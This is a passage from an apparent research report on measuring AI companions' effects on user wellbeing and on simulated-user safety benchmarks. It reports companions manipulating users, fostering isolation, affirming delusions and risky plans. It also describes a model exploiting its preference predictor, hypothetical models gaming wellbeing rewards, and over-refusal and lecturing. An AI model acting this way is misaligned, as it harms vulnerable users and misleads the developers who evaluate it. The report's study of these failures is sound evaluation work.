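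Engagement is also a poor substitute for measuring wellbeing. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) followed users of the mental health chatbot Ash for four weeks. Their functioning improved slightly on average. Days and minutes of use each explained only about 0.6 to 2.2% of the variation in how users were doing at the end, and the number of messages they sent did not predict it. Heavy use can even accompany decline. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a two-wave survey of Character.AI users, links sustained companionship with chatbots to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing.

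### Questionnaires, check-ins and usage signs

Three short questionnaires measure general wellbeing, depression and loneliness. The WHO-5, from the World Health Organization, asks how often five positive statements, such as having felt cheerful or woken up rested, were true over the past two weeks. The PHQ-9 asks how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered someone over the same period. Each symptom scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more out of 27 is the usual cutoff for at least moderate depression. The PHQ-8 is the same questionnaire without the question about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. A three-question version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. The widow in the table would probably report few symptoms on the PHQ-9 but a lot of loneliness on the UCLA scale, so a companion company needs more than a depression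 score.

| Method | What it captures | Burden | How a user could mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Wellbeing, symptoms or loneliness over recent weeks | A few minutes each time | Denying suicidal thoughts to avoid an alert |
| Short check-in | Mood at that moment | Seconds, but many times | Tapping the happy face to close the question |
| Inference from chats | Whatever the user happens to write about | None | Role-playing, joking or leaving things out |
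| Usage signs | When and how much someone uses the app | None | Working nights, travelling or sharing an account |

A companion can give users a wellbeing questionnaire itself. In *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), 132 adults completed the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, both alone and with a chatbot that explained unclear questions. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), an earlier report, gives an agreement score of 0.91 between the two methods, where 1 is perfect. But only 45% of participants got the same result both times, so a small difference between two scores may not reflect a change in the user's wellbeing.

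Some people also answer questionnaires carelessly. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare 750 Ash users' PHQ-9 answers with their chats. The model flagged chats that contradicted the overall score in 10.1% of cases, and 7.1% of users had given the same answer to every question.

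A bigger problem is that people stop answering. Tieleman and colleagues cite an analysis of eight remote health studies in which half the participants dropped out within 5.5 days. In another study they cite, people whose depression did not improve stopped completing the PHQ-9 sooner than people who got better. Suppose that 50 users improve by six points and 50 do not improve, so the average improvement is three points. If 40 of the first group and 20 of the second answer the final questionnaire, the company will calculate an average improvement of four points.

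Short check-ins record ups and downs that a monthly questionnaire misses. A single answer is unreliable, but a two-week average is steadier. The companion should ask at varied times, because answers given at the end of a pleasant chat mostly reflect the chat. Frequent questions also make people more careless and less likely to answer, so one question a day is probably better than five.

An AI companion can look for signs of depression in usage patterns without asking the user any questions. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) linked 187,093 conversations from 766 people to their PHQ-8 depression scores. Participants at or above the cutoff of 10 had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 pm and 5 am, compared with 9.7% for the others. The groups overlap heavily. If one person were picked at random from each group, the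 person at or above the cutoff would have the larger share of late-night conversations only about 60% of the time.

Sehgal and colleagues note that people may use a chatbot late at night because of insomnia or loneliness, but also because they work shifts or care for someone. A change in one user's habits might therefore be more informative than a comparison between users. For example, a user who began chatting at 3 am last month may be having trouble sleeping, while one who has always done so may be a night nurse. Sehgal and colleagues did not test this, because they measured symptoms only once.

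### Telling change from noise

In 1991 the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax set out a standard way to judge whether a change in someone's score is larger than measurement error would explain, the reliable change index:

reliable change index = score difference ÷ (SD × √(2(1 − *r*)))

SD is the standard deviation, which describes how widely scores vary between people. The scale's reliability, *r*, describes how consistently it measures people who have not changed, from 0 to 1. The typical error in one score is SD × √(1 − *r*). The formula includes a 2 because a difference involves two scores, each with its own error. Measurement error alone would produce an index above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

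For an illustrative scale with an SD of 6 and a reliability of 0.84, the divisor is 6 × √0.32, or about 3.4. A change must therefore exceed 1.96 × 3.4, or about 6.7 points, to count as reliable. A 5-point fall gives an index of about 1.5, so it is not reliable evidence of change.

Clinicians generally regard a 5-point change on the PHQ-9 as meaningful. That threshold is a judgement about how much a change matters, while the reliable change index tests whether the change is larger than measurement error would explain, so a change can pass one test and fail the other. If scores have an SD of 6, a scale needs a reliability above about 0.91 for a 5-point change in one person to count as reliable.

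A company can detect smaller changes by taking more measurements. If it averages four scores from before a possible change and four from after it, and the errors are independent, the threshold in the example halves to about 3.3 points. The company should also compare new scores with the user's usual level, not just with the previous score, because three successive declines of three points would each look like noise even though the user's score had fallen by nine points.

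However, a threshold that works for one patient produces many false alarms on a large service. About 2.5% of people who have not changed will appear to have reliably worsened, so if a million stable users each completed two questionnaires, there would be about 25,000 false alarms.

### Estimating wellbeing from chats

Inferring wellbeing from chats is attractive because users don't have to answer questionnaires, which they can tire of. Recent studies mostly estimate depression scores, which measure something narrower than wellbeing.

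The strongest result from real conversations with a chatbot comes from Tieleman and colleagues, who all work for Ash's maker. They trained a language model to estimate a user's PHQ-9 score from the first week of chats, using data from 3,953 users and holding out 422 of them for the final test. The estimates were off by 3.98 points on average and had a correlation of 0.67 with the real scores. Giving everyone the average score would have been off by about 5 points, so using the chats reduced the error by about a fifth.

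The model's AUC at the cutoff of 10 was 0.88. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random person above the cutoff higher than a random person below it, and guessing would give 0.5. But the model's estimates were too close to the middle of the scale. It put only one of the 29 users with minimal symptoms and 40% of those with severe depression in the right band. People with severe depression, whom a company would most want to find, are therefore among those the model is most likely to underestimate.

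Ordinary chatbot use reveals much less. Sehgal and colleagues' best model had an AUC of 0.591. It found 49% of the participants above the cutoff, but only 34% of the people it flagged were above it, compared with 25% if people had been picked at random. The researchers conclude that this is too weak for screening. Their model used counts of different kinds of words, while Tieleman and colleagues used a large language model, so the method may explain part of the gap. The gap is probably also due to people using Ash to discuss their mental health and ChatGPT for many other things. Results for a companion whose users discuss both their bad days and everyday interests may fall somewhere between the two.

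Interviews make the task easier because the interviewer asks about symptoms. Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, estimated PHQ-8 scores from clinical interviews with an average error of 2.91 points. Tieleman and colleagues cite research showing that many models tested on the same set of interviews got much of their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted questions.

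None of these results shows that a model can follow one person over time. *LongCounsel-8* (Li, He and Wu, 2026) tested this on 7,749 simulated clients, each with five counselling sessions and a known PHQ-8 score for every session. It compared five methods, including Lee and colleagues', with a baseline that assumed no client ever changed. None estimated change as accurately as the baseline, which was off by 2.48 points on average, while the best method was off by 2.71.

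An estimate of how much a client's depression score has changed between two sessions includes the errors in both scores. These errors cancel if the method scores the client three points too low both times. But if it scores them three points too low in the first session and three points too high in the second, it will show a six-point rise even though the client has not changed.

The methods had some use, because the baseline can never detect a change. Without access to earlier sessions, they got the direction of large changes right 72 to 84% of the time. But they detected at most 40% of the times a client crossed the cutoff in either direction.

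Including earlier sessions in the input made the methods worse at detecting recovery. When clients improved by about seven points, Lee and colleagues' method estimated an average improvement of 2.3 points from the current session alone and 0.4 points when earlier sessions were included. Li, He and Wu suggest that old descriptions of symptoms kept the symptom estimates high. A companion that remembers past disclosures could make the same mistake. The clients were simulated, so real conversations could give different results.

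The same problem affects the Ash model. Its average error of 3.98 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5, so if the errors in two estimates were independent, a user's estimated score would have to change by about 14 points to count as a reliable change. The errors are probably not independent, because someone who writes gloomily may get too high a score every time, so the real threshold may be lower. Tieleman and colleagues measured each user only once and acknowledge that the model needs testing on changes within users before anyone uses it for alerts.

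Another objection may hold even if models improve. Morrin and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, because people in very different states can use similar words. For example, two users may both write that everything finally makes sense, when one is calm and open to doubt and the other has not slept for days and can't be persuaded otherwise. Morrin and colleagues add that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, while people whose thoughts are hard to follow may pose no danger to anyone.

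People in similar states can also use different words. Tieleman and colleagues cite a model trained on White people's Facebook posts whose estimates correlated with depression scores at 0.39 among White participants but only 0.13 among Black participants. A company that relied on such a model would overlook some groups more than others, and might never notice unless it checked the model's estimates against questionnaires.

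Text still has some value, since the Ash results are well above chance. But because of this objection, a companion should respond to an estimate by asking the user a question rather than drawing a conclusion about them. Morrin and colleagues recommend combining transcripts with measures of the person, such as how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, how strong their urge to continue is and how they sleep that night. A companion could ask about most of these within a minute.

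### What happens when a company trains on these measures

Companies use measurements to train models as well as to monitor users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of increasing engagement. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. The team also assessed safety and how well the characters followed instructions, but did not list users' wellbeing among its measures.

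The team mainly trained the model on the preferences of paid annotators. It also built models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs up, and used both predictions to choose example replies for training. Neither signal distinguishes a good reply from a harmful one. On the first, a reply fails if the user closes the app to phone a friend, but succeeds if the user writes again to repeat that they want to leave, as most people in De Freitas and colleagues' sample did after manipulative farewells. Training on the thumbs up can reward flattery.

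Even engagement was hard to optimise. A model that predicted users' preferences rated version 12's replies above its predecessor's more than 70% of the time, but engagement fell when real users tried the new version. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chat model had exploited weaknesses in the predictor, and they became suspicious of any predicted win rate above 65%.

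Users benefited in some ways, because later versions refused fewer harmless requests and lectured people less. But *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) notes that XiaoIce's developers also measured long-term engagement by the number of conversation turns per session. A user who cannot stop chatting scores higher on that measure than one who got what they needed and left.

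Approval has a similar weakness. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer, and people comparing single replies would probably prefer it. But if it is repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from facing the possibility that the other person is not interested. Any harm appears long after the replies that contributed to it, which makes it hard to identify the replies that training should discourage.

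A model rewarded for raising users' wellbeing scores could do so without helping anyone. It could cheer users up just before the questionnaire or steer them away from painful subjects. If software inferred the score from chats, the model could learn to elicit cheerful words. It could also raise the average by driving unhappy users away. And it might discourage a woman from leaving a controlling partner, because her score would probably fall for the first few months.

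Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one widely available mode, which users choose for themselves, that aims at long-term wellbeing. Users could ask it to carry out requests, think with them or challenge them. It would explain briefly why it disagreed, and users could overrule it. They suggest three kinds of training signal:

- The cheapest rewards features of single replies that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty.
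- A more expensive one uses a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out.
- The most expensive compares whole conversations by their later results, such as whether people regret a decision.

The proposal has problems, some of which Anderson and colleagues discuss. Follow-up surveys are noisy and intrusive, and a company that trains for wellbeing has to choose someone's idea of a good life. Letting users opt in reduces the paternalism, but it also lets the people who most want agreement avoid the mode. The predictive model could also fail as Meta's did.

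Anderson and colleagues propose using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated them. This is sensible, and a company should also permanently keep at least one measure out of training. For example, if it trains the model on thumbs-up ratings and regret surveys, it can still use a loneliness scale to check whether users are better off. If it also trains on the loneliness scale, an improved score becomes weaker evidence that users are better off.

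### Responding to a downward trend

Suppose Dana, from the earlier examples, agrees to complete a PHQ-9 every month and scores 7, 8, 7 and then 15. The eight-point rise exceeds the illustrative threshold of 6.7, so the companion has a reason to respond.

The companion should first ask Dana whether the score matches how she has been. The PHQ-9 includes questions about sleep, tiredness, appetite and concentration, so a week of flu could account for most of the rise. If Dana's mother has died, the change is real but may be ordinary grief, and Dana may want company more than a warning about depression. If she can't explain the rise, the companion could suggest seeing a doctor and offer her a summary of her scores to take along. If she mentions suicidal thoughts, it should respond to them immediately, whatever the trend.

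The companion should also consider whether it is contributing to the problem. If Dana has started chatting for hours and stopped seeing her sister, offering more conversation may make things worse. Anderson and colleagues recommend slowing the conversation down, naming the pattern and asking what the user wants before making stronger suggestions. Sehgal and colleagues suggest optional summaries of recurring themes, because users may learn to dismiss a prompt that appears every time they mention their health.

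Tracking helps most when someone can act on it. According to Li, He and Wu, giving clinicians repeated symptom scores improves treatment outcomes, while screening patients once does not. A clinician who sees a patient getting worse can change the treatment. A companion that only shows a user a graph may help much less, so letting users share their scores with a therapist could be more valuable than estimating their wellbeing more accurately.

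A company can also act on trends across many users. If loneliness scores rise after a model update, the company can investigate and reverse the update without deciding which individuals are unwell. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of people, but errors from dropout do not, so the company would have to check who had stopped answering.

### Whether monitoring makes a companion a medical device

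In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating a disease, but generally not if it is intended for general wellness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updated its wellness guidance in January 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA updates two digital health final guidance documents*, ongoing alerts or monitoring intended to manage a disease or condition fall outside the wellness category. The law firm adds that the FDA has not explained how a wellness product may tell a user to seek professional advice. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises companies that want to stay in the wellness category to avoid features that could imply diagnosis, thresholds or medical management.

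A companion that asks the WHO-5 questions each month and shows users their answers is therefore probably a wellness product. One that infers a PHQ-9 score from private chats, tells users when they have reached the threshold for moderate depression and keeps checking for relapse looks much more like a medical device. The system in *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* (Alemi, Wojtusiak and colleagues, 2025) looks even more like one, because its developers designed it to give a presumed diagnosis and recommend antidepressants. A "not medical advice" disclaimer may not help much if a companion's features and marketing suggest otherwise.

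There is no close precedent. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), written for the app maker Veisund, found that none of the 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's September 2026 list was a generative AI product for a mental health condition. An FDA advisory committee discussed such products in November 2025, but TechInformed reports that it focused on a hypothetical prescription chatbot for major depression, not on companions.

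In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which drew hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the paper's approach would base risk on how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A wellbeing graph that only the user sees would then carry less risk than an automatic message to the user's family, even if both used the same score.

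The current line could discourage companies from finding out whether their products do harm. A company that measures depression in its users may need authorisation, while one that never measures it has no thresholds or alerts to explain to a regulator. The FDA could reduce this incentive by confirming that a company may survey its users and study the results in aggregate without its companion being regulated as a medical device. It could also do so by reserving device rules for products that assess or treat individuals.

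## Testing companions with simulated users

Tracking wellbeing reveals harm only after users have suffered it. A developer can look for dangerous behaviour before release by having a language model play the user in hundreds of conversations with the companion. No vulnerable person takes part, and the developer can repeat the test on every new version. Transluce's evaluation and Anthropic's long test conversations both use this method.

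### How a simulated test works

The benchmark CompanionEval, which Liao and colleagues built in October 2026 and also used to train their CompanionGuard classifier, follows five steps.

1. The researchers define the failures. They split 13 kinds of harmful behaviour into 135 specific ones, such as a companion declaring love for someone else while in a romance with the user.
2. They write personas. Each combines attributes such as age, job, mood and number of close friends. A language model removes contradictions, such as a married schoolchild, and the researchers sample 100 personas for each kind of harm, which gives 1,300 test settings.
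3. A language model writes a companion character to suit each persona, and a two-sentence scenario. The scenario describes what has just happened to the user and how the user will bring up the risky subject.
4. One model plays the user and the tested model plays the companion. The tested model receives only its character description and the conversation so far, so nothing tells it that this is a test or which failure the test is looking for.
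5. An LLM judge reads the dialogue, labels it safe or unsafe, and cites the replies that were unsafe.

To test whether a companion discourages users from seeing friends, the simulated user might play a divorced nurse who confides in almost nobody, while the companion plays her devoted boyfriend, Marcus. She says that a friend has invited her out on Saturday and that she feels bad about leaving him alone. "Go, and tell me about it afterwards" would be a safe reply, whereas "I suppose I'll just sit here" would discourage her from going. If Marcus answers well, the simulated user can try again by saying her friends never understood her anyway. A fixed list of prompts can't adapt to the companion's replies in this way.

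### What CompanionEval found

Liao and colleagues tested ten models in conversations of four lengths. A turn here means one message from the user and the reply to it.

| Turns | Unsafe dialogues, average of ten models | Best model at seven turns (GPT-5.6 Luna) | Worst model at seven turns (Qwen3-32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.80% | 1.24% | 23.02% |
| 3 | 19.71% | 3.50% | 40.49% |
| 5 | 25.08% | 5.09% | 51.30% |
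| 7 | 28.14% | 5.39% | 57.91% |

Only 16.42% of the seven-turn dialogues that became unsafe did so at the first reply. A developer who checked just the first replies would have missed about five in six of these failures.

However, a longer dialogue gives a model more chances to fail, so the rise doesn't show that models get worse as a conversation goes on. The published figures allow a rough check. In the seven-turn dialogues, the chance of failing at the first reply was about 4.6%. Among dialogues that were still safe, the chance of a first failure was about 6% at each of the second and third replies, 5% at the fourth and fifth, and 3% at the last two. The weakest models had often failed by then, which would lower the later figures. Still, there is no sign that the risk rose with each reply.

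These failure rates don't measure ordinary use, because the model playing the user had instructions to apply pressure and provoke a specific failure. Liao and colleagues also chose that model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, because it exposed the most failures. In a trial with three tested models, 18.65% of dialogues were unsafe when Gemini played the user and 5.13% when GPT-4o mini did. The choice of simulated user can also change how the tested models rank. GPT-5.6 Luna did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash when Gemini played the user, but slightly worse when Luna did, although each comparison involved only a handful of failures.

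Liao and colleagues also report that the five safest models remain more vulnerable to relational harms (disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity) than to the other nine kinds (9.54% versus 6.37%). Nearly all of this gap comes from infidelity, which averaged 18.6%, while the other three relational harms averaged about 6.5%. A companion that flirts with someone else in a story may hurt its user, but the infidelity rate is much weaker evidence of danger than a similar rate for manipulation would be.

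### What four other tests add

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), from the US mental health company Spring Health, covers only suicide risk. It uses 100 personas, including ten who are not at risk. Without these ten, a chatbot that treated every user as suicidal would look very safe. The judge answers up to 35 narrow questions about each conversation, so the developer learns what went wrong as well as how often. A full run costs about $220, which even a small company could afford before each release.

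VERA-MH has separate questions for whether a chatbot notices risk and whether it asks about it. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians rate 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The clinicians faulted a chatbot for missing signs of risk in only 4 of 270 ratings, but in 144 they faulted it for not finding out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

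*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, which tests whether a reply that suits one user harms another. It pairs five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as seeking agreement or permission to do something risky, to make 30 psychiatric profiles. Simulated users with each profile had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. A judge scored each conversation on 13 dimensions of risk.

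The profiles matter because the same reassurance can affect users differently. Telling someone that a door handle is clean usually settles the question, but for a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder, the relief reinforces the urge to ask, and the user soon asks again. The researchers found that risk depended on the combination of a user's vulnerability and aim. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally elicited little concerning behaviour from the chatbot, except when they sought dependence on it or approval for risky actions. Kinds of risk also traded off against one another, so a developer who trains away one fault should check that another has not grown.

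In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) tested eight chatbots on psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scenarios in which a clinician wrote all the user's messages in advance. In each scenario, the user becomes increasingly delusional over 12 turns and finally asks for help with something harmful. The scenarios come in pairs, with the user stating the delusion and harmful intent openly in one version and hiding them behind ordinary-sounding requests in the other. The chatbots had six chances to suggest outside help and took an average of 2.89 in the open versions and 1.55 in the veiled ones.

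Fixed scripts make such comparisons fair because every chatbot gets the same messages. But a chatbot that challenges the delusion gets the same next message as one that encourages it, so psychosis-bench can measure how a chatbot responds to a worsening user but not whether it makes the user worse.

Tests with simulated users mostly use models without the app around them. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) instead tested Replika, using software that typed into the live app. The nine personas included people with depression, eating disorders and post-traumatic stress disorder. Each began with 40 exchanges of getting-to-know-you chat, because companion apps may treat a new account differently from an established one. A second model checked that every message fit the persona and had it rewritten if it didn't.

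In a test with simulated users, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, as were 35.7% of Character.AI's when the test was repeated. Few of the harmful replies were hostile. About 91% of Replika's replies supported or echoed the user, which became dangerous when the user was planning something risky. Replika gave no harmful replies in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, but 62.5% were harmful when a persona with an eating disorder planned to compensate for eating. When a depressed persona was withdrawing from other people, 46.9% were harmful, including "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Each scenario's rate comes from only about 30 replies, but the differences are large enough to suggest that a companion can respond safely to suicidal thoughts and still be unsafe in other situations.

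| Test | Who writes the user's messages | Longest conversation | What the judge scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionEval | A model told which failure to provoke | 7 turns | The dialogue, as safe or unsafe |
| VERA-MH | A model playing one of 100 personas | 30 turns | Five aspects of the conversation |
| SIM-VAIL | A model playing one of 30 profiles | 10 turns | Each turn and the whole conversation |
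| psychosis-bench | A clinician, in advance | 12 turns | Agreement with delusions, help with harm, and offers of support, turn by turn |
| Replika test | A model, with a second model checking | 15 turns per scenario, after the warm-up | Each reply, as harmful or not |

### The case for scoring the whole dialogue

Morrin and colleagues argue that safety tests should score the whole course of a dialogue and not its last reply. They compare this to medical training, where examiners watch a trainee's entire interview with an actor and do not grade the final sentence. Au Yeung is an author of both this article and psychosis-bench, which the article presents as a step in the right direction. The argument rests on four premises:

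- Serious harm often develops gradually.
- Most tests grade only the end of a short conversation.
- The course of a conversation contains information about risk that the last reply does not.
- Researchers can measure that course well enough to use it.

The evidence for gradual harm comes mainly from individual cases, such as that of Adam Raine, who exchanged more than 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. Microsoft also found in 2023 that its Bing chatbot strayed from its intended tone in long conversations, and temporarily limited their length. But people report such cases because they ended badly, so the cases can't show how often long conversations cause harm. Morrin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and want clinicians to collect data systematically. In SIM-VAIL, concerning behaviour increased over a conversation, most steeply with manic and psychotic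 users, but the CompanionEval results show no sign that the risk per reply grows. The idea that harm builds up over a conversation is plausible for delusions and mania, but less well supported for harmful behaviour in general.

All five tests in the table consider more than the last reply, so Morrin and colleagues' claim that most tests grade only the ending is less fair now than when they made it. But a single label for a whole dialogue may not show when it went wrong. Morrin and colleagues make this criticism of Anthropic's multi-turn results from late 2025, which were overall scores.

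Grading only the last reply can mislead. A chatbot might end with the same helpline number whether it suggested outside help as soon as the user mentioned spying neighbours or agreed about the neighbours for nine turns first. SIM-VAIL found a group of "recovery" conversations, in which risk rose and then fell, and a grade for the last reply would miss the rise. However, a conversation's average turn-by-turn score had a correlation of 0.87 with the judge's single score for the whole conversation, so the single score already captures much of the risk. Scoring each turn mainly adds the timing, which developers can use to find the reply that needs fixing.

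The weakest premise is that the course of a conversation can be measured reliably. Automated judges can label every turn cheaply, but, like classifiers that check every message, they raise more false alarms the longer a conversation runs. With a 2% false alarm rate and independent errors, more than half of safe 40-turn conversations would contain at least one false alarm. Developers would then often investigate a "first failure" that never happened. It would help to have people check a sample of flagged turns and to count only failures that two judges agree on.

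The argument supports also scoring the course of a dialogue, but it doesn't justify dropping checks on single replies, which Morrin and colleagues also consider essential for acute hazards. A reply that tells a suicidal user how to die is a failure however good the other 39 are. For slower harms, it seems especially useful to measure how many turns pass before the first failure and how often the companion then recovers.

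Morrin and colleagues also want tests of how conversations end. They liken an abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out of the room, and point out that ending psychotherapy early is associated with worse outcomes. This is weak evidence about chatbots, partly because patients who are doing badly may be more likely to leave. But it is a good reason to measure the effect of a refusal before assuming it is safe.

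### Whether simulated users resemble real ones

Simulated users can make a companion look more dangerous than it is if they push harder than real people do, or safer if they are too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, so the AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which used 1,000 real task-focused dialogues for comparison, also warns that simulation may give optimistic results. Neither study concerns companions, but a person in distress is probably harder to imitate than a person with a task to complete.

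Early versions of VERA-MH had a similar problem, with simulated users who wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. After Belli and colleagues told them to write more like their personas and to leave if the chatbot was no longer helping, many left in apparent frustration.

In the validation study, clinicians rated how realistically the simulated users communicated at a median of 3 out of 5, and some found them repetitive. More seriously, when clinicians rated how openly a user disclosed suicidal thoughts on a three-level scale, they matched the level the researchers had specified only 36.5% of the time, close to the one-third expected from random guessing. A persona meant to hide its thoughts may therefore have been easier to read than intended, and guarded users are the ones a companion is most likely to miss. These results come from an earlier version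 with ten personas, and the developers have since improved the simulated users' memory of what they have said.

Ratings of realism can mislead because, as Belli and colleagues point out, clinicians may compare the simulated users with therapy patients, who talk quite differently from people typing to a chatbot. Comparing simulated conversations with real ones is more informative. *PSI-Bench* (2026) does this for simulated patients with depression, although these patients are designed for training counsellors. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), the model playing the user receives examples of a real Reddit user's writing to imitate, but imitating someone's style does not ensure that the model will react as that person would.

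*DelusionEval* (2026) reviewed earlier tests for delusions, including psychosis-bench, and found that none used real conversations between users and chatbots. Stamatis and colleagues, who audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, caution that simulated tests may misestimate how safe a deployed system is. They still consider such tests useful early in development, when there are no real conversations to examine.

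### Whether judges agree with clinicians

VERA-MH checks its judges most thoroughly. Three clinicians independently rated each of the 90 conversations, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four language models, each acting as judge, agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.77 to 0.82, so they agreed with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

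That is a good result, but the judge recognised only 77% to 85%, depending on the model, of the behaviour that most of the clinicians rated as having high potential for harm. Agreement between GPT-4o as judge and the clinicians was also lower for conversations with Gemini 3 Pro (0.71) than for those with GPT-4o (0.92). The clinicians had found longer, more complex replies harder to rate consistently. If newer chatbots write such replies, validating a judge on older ones will overstate how well it works.

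All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the scoring guide, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less. The six clinicians' most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", because a single answer on the scoring guide can move a rating from one extreme to the other.

High overall agreement can also hide poor accuracy on the safest models. CompanionEval's judge, Claude Sonnet 5, had an agreement of 0.95 with human annotators across 390 dialogues. It labelled 46% of GPT-4o mini's dialogues unsafe, close to the human figure of 44%. But it labelled 7.0% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's dialogues unsafe, about 50% more than the human figure of 4.7%.

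Other validation figures are less impressive than they look. The harm labels in the Replika test matched a human's 86.8% of the time, but labeling every reply harmless would have matched about 85% of the time if 15% of the checked replies were harmful, as in the full set. SIM-VAIL's judge almost perfectly separated conversations chosen as clearly high-risk from those chosen as clearly low-risk, but the difficult cases lie between them. Two judge models also gave very similar scores in SIM-VAIL, but this doesn't show that a clinician would agree with either.

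### Training to the test

A test becomes less informative once developers use it to train their models. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, so a model can't memorise the right replies. But its personas are public and fixed, and Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could tune a model to them or publish only its best run. A model might learn to ask these 100 personas about suicide without getting better at recognising risk in users unlike them.

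Training on simulated conversations is still worthwhile. Juneja and Lomidze suggest using their harm labels to reward better replies, which could help with the eating-disorder failures. To check whether the improvement is real, the developer needs a different test, with new personas, another model playing the user and another judge. An independent body could keep such a test private and change it regularly. Companies that publish scores should also say which version of the test they ran, with what settings and how many times.

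### Whether forty turns can stand in for months

CompanionEval's longest dialogues have seven turns and VERA-MH's have 30, while someone who sends a companion 30 messages a day will send about 5,400 in six months. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test using conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations got longer, while the October version stayed more stable. This is good evidence that developers can reduce this decline within one long conversation.

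Testing with simulated users provides much weaker evidence about a relationship than about a single conversation. Over months, a companion accumulates memories, the company may replace the model, and the user may lose a job, stop sleeping or drift away from friends. VERA-MH deliberately treats every conversation as independent, so it can't detect faults caused by memory. It also scores only the chatbot's text, not features such as pop-ups and referral to a human, so its score may understate the finished product's safety.

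Developers also cannot extrapolate from a short test to months of use. CompanionEval's simulated users push the model towards one failure in every message, and no real user does that for six months. Multiplying its failure rate per reply by thousands of messages would assume that constant pressure and predict that almost every user receives a harmful reply. Morrin and colleagues propose checking short tests against occasional long ones and against full transcripts of real conversations. If the short test ranks models in the same order as the long one, developers can use it for routine work. Until someone makes that comparison for companions, a good score over seven turns mainly shows that a model avoids early failures.

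### Continuing real conversations

One way to test how a model behaves deep into a conversation is to have it continue an existing one. Anthropic, which calls this prefilling, has newer Claude models continue real conversations between users and older models. Users shared these conversations anonymously through Claude's feedback button. The older models had handled some of them badly, so the newer model has to change course partway through.

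The technique uses a real conversation history instead of an invented one, including the user's hesitations, changes of subject and ordinary chat. It may also reveal larger differences between models. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.5 came first in both kinds of test, Sonnet 4.5 second and the older Opus 4.1 last. But the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 was 30 percentage points in simulated conversations and 55 in continued ones, so Opus 4.1 fell much further behind when it had to recover from earlier mistakes.

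Continuation tests that use conversations flagged with a feedback button may not represent typical users, and people in the deepest trouble may never press the button. The real user also can't react to the new reply, so the test shows what the model would say next but not whether it would help. A simulated user could take over from there, which would limit the problem of realism to the last part of the conversation.

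A companion company could also cut one conversation off after, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 messages, and have the new model continue from each point. If the model challenges a delusion after 10 messages but goes along with it after 1,000, the longer history is a likely cause, although the user may also have become harder to challenge. The company could then repeat the test with the companion's earlier agreement edited out.

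## Measuring effects on users over months

A companion could pass every test with simulated users and still leave real users worse off. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to mend his bicycle, what to cook and how to word a letter to his landlord. He used to take these questions to his neighbour, his mother and a colleague, and he now talks to all three less. Someone reading the transcripts would find nothing wrong, because every answer is accurate and kind.

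### Why safe replies do not show a better life

Morrin and colleagues list other harms that can develop without a single unsafe message, including compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. Conversely, a user may laugh off a reply that a judge would mark as harmful. To find out whether a companion improves someone's life, researchers have to measure how that person is doing as well as evaluate the chat.

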